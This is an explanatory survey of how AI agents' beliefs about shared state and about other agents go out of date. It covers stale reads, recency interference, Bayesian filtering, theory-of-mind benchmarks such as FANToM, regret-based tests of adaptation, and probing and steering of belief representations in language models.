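# Outdated beliefs about other agents in multi-agent AI systems: how they arise and how they are detected and measured

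## How an agent's beliefs about others go out of date

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read files, run commands, query databases or steer a robot over many steps with little supervision. Organisations have begun to run several such agents together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a personnel agent that processes a new employee and has to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll. Each agent acts on assumptions about what the others have done, what they know and what they intend. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues identify wrong assumptions of this kind as one of six main failure modes in multi-agent systems, even where a single organisation configures every agent. They call this failure deficient theory of mind. Theory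 of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend, and to use that understanding. Some of these assumptions are wrong from the start, but others go out of date when another agent moves, changes its plan, edits a file or learns something new.

Suppose two agents maintain the software of an online shop. The first reads a configuration file and finds that orders of 100 or more ship free. The second then lowers the threshold to 50. When someone asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the first agent wrongly answers no, although it read the file correctly and reasoned soundly from what it read. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, produced this failure in a coding agent by changing the file between the reading and the answer without the agent seeing the change. In practice, the change can come from another agent, a human developer or an unrelated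 program.

### Belief states and snapshots

The configuration file is an example of shared state, meaning files, records, objects or notes that several agents read and change. The first agent holds an observation snapshot, the result of a look or a tool call, which stays the same in the agent's context even after the thing it describes has changed. When the agent answers from that snapshot, it commits a stale read, which means it acts on a value that another agent has since replaced.

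An agent's belief state is what it takes to be true about the world and other agents. It may consist of text in the agent's context, explicit probabilities, or patterns in a neural network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes its input). Describing an agent as having beliefs in this sense does not imply that it is aware.

An outdated belief, called "stale" in many papers, was correct when the agent formed it but became wrong because something changed afterwards. It is one kind of false belief, a category that also includes beliefs that were never correct, such as an invented file name or a lie the agent accepted. The distinction matters for repair because checking a belief's source can expose an invention or a lie but not an outdated belief, which came from an accurate reading of a real source. To find that error, the agent must look again or be told of the change.

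A belief can also go out of date because of a change in something other than what the belief is about. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well assistants keep up with changes in a user's life, gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark doesn't contradict the first, but a commuting plan that relies on the bicycle is now useless. Similarly, an agent whose teammate reports a flat battery has to infer that the teammate can no longer carry what it had promised to carry.

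All this presupposes partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the world and of what the others do. Partial observability also makes it useful for agents to have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, sort beliefs into orders. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, she forms a zero-order belief, which is about the world. If Bob sends her a message that he has found an apple in the bedroom, she forms the first-order belief that Bob believes the apple is there. A second-order belief would concern what Bob believes about her beliefs, or about someone else's. Some papers number the orders from one instead of zero.

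Beliefs of different orders can go out of date at different times. Suppose Bob tells Alice that the apple is in the bedroom, and she believes him. If someone moves the apple while both are elsewhere, her belief about the apple becomes wrong, but she is still right that Bob thinks it is in the bedroom. Her belief about Bob goes out of date when he returns to the bedroom and finds the apple gone, even though the apple has not moved again.

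### The false-belief test

Psychologists have long used a story of this kind to test theory of mind in children. *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008) retells it. Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes outside. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. Researchers then ask children where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. Five-year-olds say the basket, but three-year-olds consistently say the box, where the ball really is. The test depends on the ball being moved, because if it had stayed in the basket, a child who ignored Sally's beliefs and reported the ball's location would also have answered correctly.

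Sally's belief is false because it is outdated. The child, who has watched everything, must keep track of both where the ball is and where Sally thinks it is. An agent can be in either position. Sometimes it has seen a change that a teammate missed, and must keep track of the teammate's outdated belief as well as the facts. Often it has missed the change itself, as Sally did, and it cannot detect the change just by being good at reasoning about what others believe.

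In a companion test from 1990, Debbie Zaitchik had Sally take a Polaroid of the ball in the basket before Anne moved it, then asked children where the ball would be in the picture. Children with autism, who as a group tend to fail the original test, passed this one, so understanding that a record can be out of date is evidently a different ability from understanding that a person's belief can be. An observation snapshot is like the photograph in that it accurately records one moment but doesn't include later changes.

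### Old observations in a language model's context

A language model agent chooses each action based on its context, the text the model receives at that point. The context begins with instructions, and the surrounding software appends each action and its result, usually without revising earlier entries. If the agent reads a file twice and the file changes in between, both versions remain in the context, and neither is marked as current or outdated. If another agent edits the file after the last reading, the context contains no record of the edit. Liu and colleagues call an observation stale when it remains in context but no longer matches what a fresh read would return. Work on coding agents describes an agent as out of sync when its beliefs no longer match the codebase.

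Models can rely on outdated information even when the update is in their context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of reassignments of the same variable and asked for its latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on long texts without reassignments, but got worse as old values accumulated in texts of the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models handled more updates before they made the same mistake.

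Even when the models answered with an old value, they still encoded the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a belief from a model's internal activations. On dialogues that the models had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of about 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3 to 6% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The models had the current value but failed to select it. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier positions in its text, and in Qwen the old values' share of that weight was 19 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers. The arithmetic of attention helps explain why. In a simplified one-layer model, a position with score s receives weight in proportion to e^(s/T), where T is a constant. If four old values match the question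 as well as the current one does, they together take four fifths of the weight and leave one fifth for the current value. Each further update adds another old value and reduces the current value's share, even though the current value matches the question as well as before.

Labeling an old value as historical reduces errors but does not eliminate them. When a dialogue mentioned the old value again shortly before the question, Qwen returned an old value in at least three quarters of cases. Stating explicitly that the mention was historical reduced this to 25.5%. (GPT-4o made no such errors in a matched test.) Stronger models handle short dialogues well but struggle with longer histories. On warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's attempts hit the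 output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the current state instead of the history. These logs require tracking long chains of dependent moves, so the failures include bookkeeping errors as well as the reuse of old values. The tasks are also artificial and do not measure how often deployed agents fail.

Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun found in *Unable to Forget* (2025) that when a value had been updated only a few times, models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. After many updates, the wrong answers shifted to much older values and eventually to values that had never appeared. Sourav Chattaraj and Kanak Raj compared 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) and found that in all of them, early values interfered with recall of later ones more than the other way round. More than 97% of the wrong retrievals carried no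 sign of uncertainty, so a teammate deciding whether to trust such an answer would usually get no warning from the answer itself.

### How beliefs should change with time and evidence

In planning theory, an agent should keep its beliefs current by assigning a probability to each possible state of the world and revising these probabilities after each action and observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) give the standard rule for this revision in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, and note that the resulting belief state is enough to summarise the agent's entire past. The rule is a Bayesian filter, which Wang and colleagues divide into two steps. Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agents take actions a, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observation o if the world is then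 in s′.

Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′)

The prediction step adjusts the old belief for changes that may have happened since. The correction step then reweights each state by how well it explains the new evidence. The ∝ sign means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent sees its teammate in the kitchen and then turns to other work. At each step the teammate leaves with probability 0.1, and once gone it never returns. Prediction alone gives a chance of 0.9 that the teammate is still there after one step, 0.48 after seven, and 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, after ten. Now add some evidence. A teammate who had left would have reported it by now with probability 0.8, and one who stayed would send nothing. No report has come. Silence was certain if the teammate stayed and had probability 0.2 if it left, so the chance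 that it is still in the kitchen is

0.35 × 1 / (0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73.

So silence has roughly doubled the chance that the teammate is still where it was last seen. The agent can infer this only because it knows something about its teammate's habits. If the channel loses half of all messages, a departed teammate's report arrives with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the chance after the same silence is only 0.47. An agent that wrongly assumes the channel is reliable will be too confident in an old sighting, and it will receive no message to correct it.

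A language model agent does not ordinarily run this calculation. The line in its context that places the teammate in the kitchen is the same after ten steps as after one. Unless the model reasons about elapsed time, it stays just as confident in that belief until something contradicts it. Wang and colleagues imitate the filter without explicit probabilities by prompting a language model to update its beliefs and then predict how they will change.

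Other agents complicate the prediction step. The simplest method treats them as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the problem with this using a game in which a player must choose between two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The player may listen for growls before choosing. Two growls from the left are good evidence that the tiger is there if the player is alone. They are weaker evidence if somebody else may be opening doors, because the situation may have changed between the two growls. The alternative is to include a model of the other agent, including its history of observations, in the belief state. This model needs an update whenever the other agent sees something new, even if nobody else saw it happen. The other agent may also be modelling the first one, so the models can nest indefinitely. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite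 depth to make approximate solutions computable.

For teams with a common goal, the usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations for each agent, the probabilities of state transitions and observations, and one reward shared by the whole team. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of actions and observations. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) point out in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, so the worst-case planning time is thought to grow doubly exponentially with the problem's size. An effective communication channel lets the agents pool their observations, which brings the problem closer to that of a single planner, which needs only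 a polynomial amount of memory.

### Why messages leave some doubt

That reduction assumes that messages arrive and that everyone can count on their arriving. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, to show what happens when this assumption fails. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B then needs to know that the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm it in turn. No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked with k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether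 it arrived, and since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it did not. The plan would therefore also work with k messages. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, where B has never heard of the plan. The generals lack common knowledge of the attack, which would require that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study a version in which the parties make random choices that whoever blocks the messages cannot see. The probability of disagreement after R rounds then falls to 1/R, which they prove is the lowest possible.

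Most shared work tolerates poor coordination better than a battle does. A coding agent that learns of an edit a step late can usually redo its part, and Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of agreement that real systems can reach, such as coordination within a bounded time. They also note that if all processors base what they know on the contents of one common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. An agent that reads a file from a shared folder and then works from the copy in its context no longer meets this condition, so common knowledge is no longer guaranteed.

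### Five questions about an outdated belief

"The agent had an outdated belief" can describe several different failures, and a test that reports one score will not tell them apart. Chao and colleagues put three kinds of request to assistants about the cyclist with the broken leg. One asks outright whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the cycling for granted and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last simply asks for a commuting plan for the week. The best model got 55.2% right overall, and models often retrieved the newer information without acting on it. These are beliefs about a user, but the same gap can open between teammates. Applied to the online shop, five questions need separate answers:

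1. Is the agent's belief outdated? The first agent's context gives a threshold of 100 and the file now gives 50. Answering this takes access to both.
2. Does the agent notice? It might reread the file, ask its colleague or express doubt, all before it has a new figure.
3. Does it correct the belief? One way to find out is to ask for the threshold. The reply is an elicited belief, which may differ from what a probe finds in the activations.
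4. Does it act on the correction? It should grant free shipping on the order of 60, and any code it writes should use 50.
5. Can it tell that another agent's belief is outdated? This one falls to the second agent, which made the change and could work out that its colleague had read the file beforehand.

An agent recovers when it notices the change, corrects its belief, acts accordingly and completes the task in the changed world. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on another. For example, an agent that rereads every file before each answer will reply correctly without noticing that anything changed. The second agent in the shop has no outdated belief about the threshold, but it may never consider that its colleague has one.

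## Predicting someone who missed a change: grid worlds and conversations

To work well with its colleague, the second agent in the online shop has to predict what that colleague will do while relying on the old free-shipping threshold. Researchers have tested this by letting a model see everything that happens and then asking about someone who missed part of it. The model's own information stays current, so these tests address only the last of the five questions, whether it can tell that someone else's belief is outdated.

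### A network that watches agents in a maze

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in small grid mazes (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). Each maze contained four coloured objects and a star. An agent earned the most reward by reaching the star and then its favourite object, which differed from agent to agent. It could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it, but it could remember what it had passed and go back for it.

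Each time an agent stepped on the star, the four objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly trading places. An agent that saw the swap changed its plans. If the objects were more than two squares away, the agent didn't see the swap, and its next move was the same as if they had stayed put.

A separate network, the ToMnet, watched these agents and learned to predict them. It has three parts:

- The character net reads records of the agent's past episodes in other mazes and condenses them into a list of numbers, which can capture things like its favourite object or how far it sees.
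- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current maze and produces a second list, standing for what the agent may now know or want.
- The prediction net combines both lists with the current state of the maze. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next move and for the objects it will take, along with a forecast of where it will go.

The researchers trained the three parts together, purely on how well they predicted behaviour, and gave the network no rule about what agents can see. They trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

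For their version of the false-belief test, they steered an agent past its favourite object and on to the star, and then either swapped the objects or left them alone. They measured how much the swap reduced the agent's chance of turning back towards the old place:

reduction = [P(turn back | no swap) − P(turn back | swap)] / P(turn back | no swap)

The reduction was large when the agent could see the swap and zero when it could not. The ToMnet saw every swap, yet it correctly predicted that an agent that had missed one would head for the old place. It also predicted that the agent would later correct its course. Its main error was to treat the limit of the agent's vision as less sharp than it was, so it slightly overestimated the effect of distant swaps on behaviour.

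It is less clear whether the network represented anything like a belief. A ToMnet trained without any swaps made much the same predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of false beliefs can arise just from watching competent agents with limited sight. But the network may only have learned that distant squares have little influence on an agent's next move, which would produce the right predictions in the swap test, including the blurred edge. In a follow-up, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and the ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour alone. This is better evidence, but the ToMnet needed the agents' reports during training, and the researchers did not expect to have such reports in realistic settings.

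### People who leave a conversation

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, took the problem from mazes to small talk. They used a language model to write 256 conversations in which people leave, for a coffee or a phone call, and others join while the talk continues. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her new dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back, and nobody repeats the breed. The model under test reads the whole exchange and answers three kinds of question about this one fact:

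- **Belief:** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The right answer is that she doesn't know. The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability:** Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model lists the people and also answers yes or no for each one.
- **Information access:** Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The format is the same, but the question supplies the fact, so the model doesn't have to find it first.

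All of these depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that had worked that out should get every one right, so Kim and colleagues added a strict score, called "All", which counts a set of questions only if the model answers every one correctly. (It leaves out the free-form belief answer, which a still stricter version includes.)

Unlike Sally, who has an outdated belief to act on, Kailey never had a view about the breed and would ask. FANToM therefore mostly tests whether a model can track who knows what. A model needs this ability to spot an outdated belief, but it would still have to work out what someone will do with the old information.

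In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief in 73.3% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It listed the right people in only 37.8% of answerability questions and 36.4% of information-access questions, and it got every question right in 12.3% of sets (its All score). If its errors on the three formats had been unrelated, its All score would have been about 10% (0.733 × 0.378 × 0.364), so its success on one question was a poor predictor of its success on the next. People scored 93.8%, 90.6% and 90.6% on the same formats and got 87.5% of sets entirely right, compared with the 77% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Their mistakes were concentrated in a few sets, as you would expect if they answered every question from one mental picture of the conversation.

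### Results on newer models

Later models improved a lot, though unevenly. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested models on a sample of 64 conversations. GPT-4o scored 11.1% on the strict measure when it answered directly and 40.7% when it reasoned step by step first. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason before answering, scored 37.9%, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, never got above 1.9%. The researchers also tried thought-tracing, a method similar to a Bayesian filter but carried out in words. The model writes down four guesses about what a character is thinking and weights each by how well it explains what the character does next. With both thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 54.7%.

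A re-run in 2026 used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strict measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%. The models still did worse when they had to list everyone who knew something than when they could choose between two stated beliefs. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when they asked models to write out beliefs. Every model did worse on what the characters believed than on plain facts about the world.

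In the re-run, the models sometimes credited a character with information he had missed, and sometimes failed to credit one who had heard it. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story, because Josue had told it to the group. In another, Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Cash is there and hears Jada reply to her, but GPT-5.5 left him off the list of people who knew, apparently because he never said anything to confirm it.

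These errors would affect a team differently. If an agent wrongly assumes that a teammate knows about a change, it won't pass on the news, and the teammate will keep using old information. If it wrongly assumes that the teammate doesn't know, it will usually just repeat the news. Reducing one error can increase the other. In the 2023 tests, step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to list people who had missed the information, but it made most of them more likely to leave out people who had heard it.

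A test that contains only false beliefs would miss this second error. The 2025 study also used reworded stories about moved objects, and in some of them the character saw the move. At its highest reasoning effort, o3-mini answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions. It had apparently learned to treat characters in such stories as out of date. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, answering 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions correctly.

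De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report an example of the same habit in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu returns. Every model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude, got this wrong. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The models correctly inferred that Adu's belief was outdated when he returned, but they missed that he would see the flower on walking in, since it is apparently in plain view. On most other tasks, models that reasoned first were less affected by small changes in wording. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer rather than acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

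### How much the scores depend on the test

The rise from 12.3% to 67.4% somewhat overstates the progress, because the lower figure is for GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning. With it, the same model scored 26.6%, a fairer baseline for newer models that reason before they answer. Even that baseline is unstable, because nominally the same version of GPT-4 scored only 14.8% when the researchers repeated the test in October 2023. A small model they had trained on other FANToM conversations scored 53.7% that year.

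The grading also changed. In 2023, a program checked answers by matching text, and judged free-form answers by their similarity to the two candidate beliefs. The re-run used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which is probably better at recognising correct answers in unexpected wording. Some of the GPT-4 answers marked wrong in 2023 might therefore have passed under the new grader. Grading the old and new answers with the same method would show how much of the increase is real.

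The human figure of 87.5% is also rough. It comes from 11 computer science students who answered 32 sets in total, with one student per set, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant for people, while the models had to get those right too. Models probably still trail people on this test, but the gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

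Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to a group that includes Elena. After Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have taken her for Elena. This was marked wrong in the re-run, although it looks at least as good as the official answer.

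This case is probably not the only one. Kim and colleagues' instructions for generating the conversations described each newcomer as someone who "comes back" after leaving. The same problem appears in a sample printed in their paper, where Hazel leaves to look after her pet and a little later Alec, who hasn't spoken before, says he's back. In another sample, Gina misses Anna's account of how she stayed motivated during hard workouts, and later hears Anna say that upbeat music helps her get in the zone. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music, but "Gina doesn't know" would be just as reasonable. Crowdworkers checked the belief answers and the researchers removed about 8.6% of the sets, but cases like these remained. The key must therefore account for some of the remaining gap between models and a perfect score.

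Results also depend on how answers are scored. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% for GPT-5.4 on FANToM, but this is ordinary accuracy. A model that gets each of five questions right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time, so the 90% and the 67.4% for GPT-5.5 may describe similar performance. Sun and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's other conversations, among other tasks, and raised its accuracy from 78% to 95%. A high score can therefore reflect practice on this type of conversation, and may not carry over to a team of agents sharing a codebase.

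### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

The ToMnet and the models tested in FANToM are outside observers that see every event and only have to make predictions. An agent in a team may have missed events itself, and it has to decide what to do about a teammate whose beliefs are outdated.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only prediction. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. We can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner correctly will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model. To measure adaptation they use regret, which is the reward the best possible response to this partner would have earned, minus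 the reward the model actually earned:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward from the best response in round t and rₜ is the model's own reward.

They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best response is paper, and choosing at random scores about 1 point less per round on average. They also asked each model to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on its predictions.

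| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move but played only slightly better than random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap". *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue, testing separately whether a model can infer a speaker's state of mind and whether it can use that to predict how the conversation will develop.

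Showing a model its own prediction of its partner's next move may not be enough to make it choose its own move well. When Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral its own predictions, which were 92% accurate, its regret was still 0.643 per round. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes agents that choose their moves using such predictions and also estimate how many levels deep their partner is reasoning about them.

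Riemer and colleagues accept that mixing the three moves evenly is sensible in a closed system where every player is an ideally rational AI, because no opponent can exploit it. But this strategy misses easy wins against a partner that always plays rock, and real partners, human or artificial, are often predictable.

A better reply comes from their own results. In one experiment they told Llama 3 70B exactly which move its partner was about to make. It still lost 0.238 points per round compared with the best play, nearly three times as much as the simple learning program, which had to learn the partner's habit for itself. Since the model already had the right prediction, the loss cannot have come from failing to understand the partner. The model was bad at choosing a move from a long record of past rounds and payoffs. One could therefore argue that prediction tests measure theory of mind well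 enough and that these models had a separate problem with decisions. Training models to reason seems to have largely fixed that problem, at least against such simple partners, since the distilled version of R1 did slightly better than the learning program.

Riemer and colleagues respond that the source of the failure matters little to the user. If a company lets a model act because it scored well on prediction, and the model then doesn't act on its predictions, the score was misleading. This seems right about testing, and R1 is an example of the opposite error. It played almost perfectly while predicting fewer than two thirds of its partner's moves, so a prediction test would have underrated it. But the results are much weaker evidence about whether today's best models can adapt, since they come from older open models playing very simple games.

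The partners were also unusually easy to track. For example, an agent's belief about a partner that always plays rock can never go out of date. When the partner chose each move in response to the model's previous one, the distilled R1 predicted only 38.6% of the partner's moves, and the model's regret rose from 0.074 to 0.906 per round. The model did much better with the same kind of partner in Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by coordinating. Its regret there was 0.045, compared with 0.468 for the learning program.

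## What a model says, what its activations encode and what it does

Riemer and colleagues asked their models what a partner would do next and compared the answers with the moves the models then made. Activations are another source of evidence. Suppose the second agent in the online shop, which lowered the free-shipping threshold, wrongly says that its colleague knows about the change. The agent may never have worked out that the colleague missed the change, or it may have worked this out but failed to use it in the answer. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but a probe of the agent's activations might.

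### Training a probe on a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran an early test of this kind on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using short stories from a benchmark called BigToM. In one story a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers paired each version with two statements about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

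| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The third column is also what an all-seeing observer would believe. The method has four steps:

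1. Give the model a story followed by one statement, with no question or instructions.
2. Record the output of every attention head at the last word. Attention heads are the units in each layer that carry information from earlier words to the current one.
3. For each head separately, fit a linear classifier that turns the head's output x into a probability, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until P matches the yes-or-no labels in one column of the table. The language model itself stays unchanged.
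4. Measure how often the classifier is right on stories held out of its training.

Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the best head predicted the observer's belief with 97.8% accuracy and the character's belief with 78.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Heads in most layers encoded the observer's belief. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, and those that did well were in the middle layers.

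The observer's score is easy to overrate. In a story like Noor's, the true statement always matches the latest change to the pitcher, so a head could score well just by detecting whether the statement repeats that change.

The character's belief is harder to decode because it depends on the combination of which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap. A linear classifier can't work out this combination, so if a head encoded the two facts separately, the classifier would get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The ten best heads all beat 75% by a statistically reliable margin, but only by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that Mistral had combined the facts.

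Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to pick out the correct row of the table. At the best head, it scored 79.0%, against 25% for guessing. This doesn't show that the model combines the two separate facts, because a four-way probe can combine them itself. A common concern about probes is that a flexible enough one may learn the task instead of reading off what the model has already computed. The higher accuracies the researchers got by replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network are hard to interpret for the same reason.

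### Changing answers by changing activations

A probe can also find information the model never uses. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues altered the activations and checked whether the answers changed. As the model wrote its answer, they shifted the output of each head with the most accurate probes (16 heads in Mistral) in a chosen direction. The most effective direction came from the four-way probe and pointed towards the last row of the table, where the character believes something that is no longer true.

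They then asked the model directly which of two options the character believed, and did the same with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B.

| Model and change to its activations | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, probe direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
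| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, probe direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

For Mistral, the probe direction clearly affected something the model uses, since the random direction did almost nothing and scores on general knowledge tests barely changed. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. It got many more false-belief stories right but fewer of the others, and no more pairs right than with the random direction. The change seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat any character's belief as outdated, a tendency o3-mini also showed on stories about moved objects.

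Some of Mistral's improvement may also have little to do with beliefs. In several of the examples the researchers print of answers that the change corrected, Mistral had originally described the belief correctly but chosen the wrong letter. In one example, a cat crushes the tomatoes that a chef named Juan has bought. Mistral chose the option saying that Juan believes the tomatoes are crushed, but wrote beside it that he believes they are ripe and perfect.

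Probes may also fail outside the stories they were trained on. Zhu and colleagues tested this by applying the directions from BigToM to ToMi, an older set of stories in a very different style. Mistral's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on false-belief questions and from 66.0% to 67.9% overall. The directions therefore carried over in part, at least between these two kinds of written story.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take video as well as text. The researchers generated 1,296 short videos of two agents moving between three rooms in a grid world. A closed door hides everything beyond it, so an agent can miss what the other does. They probed LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers to the last ones separated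 correct from incorrect beliefs, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a small group in Mistral. Li and colleagues think the simplicity of the grid world helped. They report that pushing activations along the probes' directions improved both models' answers without retraining.

Their labels make the result hard to interpret, though. An example counted as correct only if its point of view and its conclusion about the belief were both right, so a head could do well by detecting a mismatch between the video and the text. The training and validation sets together had only 148 examples, all from the same generator. Li and colleagues repeated the probing on MMToM-QA, a set of household videos, which better tests whether the method works on other data.

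### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can show that a belief is encoded somewhere, but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the process in Llama-3-70B, with further experiments on a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen one. The paper uses very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

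According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in four stages:

1. It tags each item by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. It stores related tags together. At the word "coffee", the activations come to hold the tags for Carla and the cup along with the tag "second drink".
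3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags reach the end of the prompt. Attention matches them with the same tags at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. The tag "second drink" leads attention to "coffee" again, and this time the model retrieves the word itself.

Each retrieval is called a lookback. It works like looking up a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then using that number to find the book.

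The evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer to the same question is "tea" instead of the original story's "coffee". The researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt in the tea story and put them in the same place in the coffee story, one layer at a time. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs they tested, so by then it had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. It did so because the copied activations held the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

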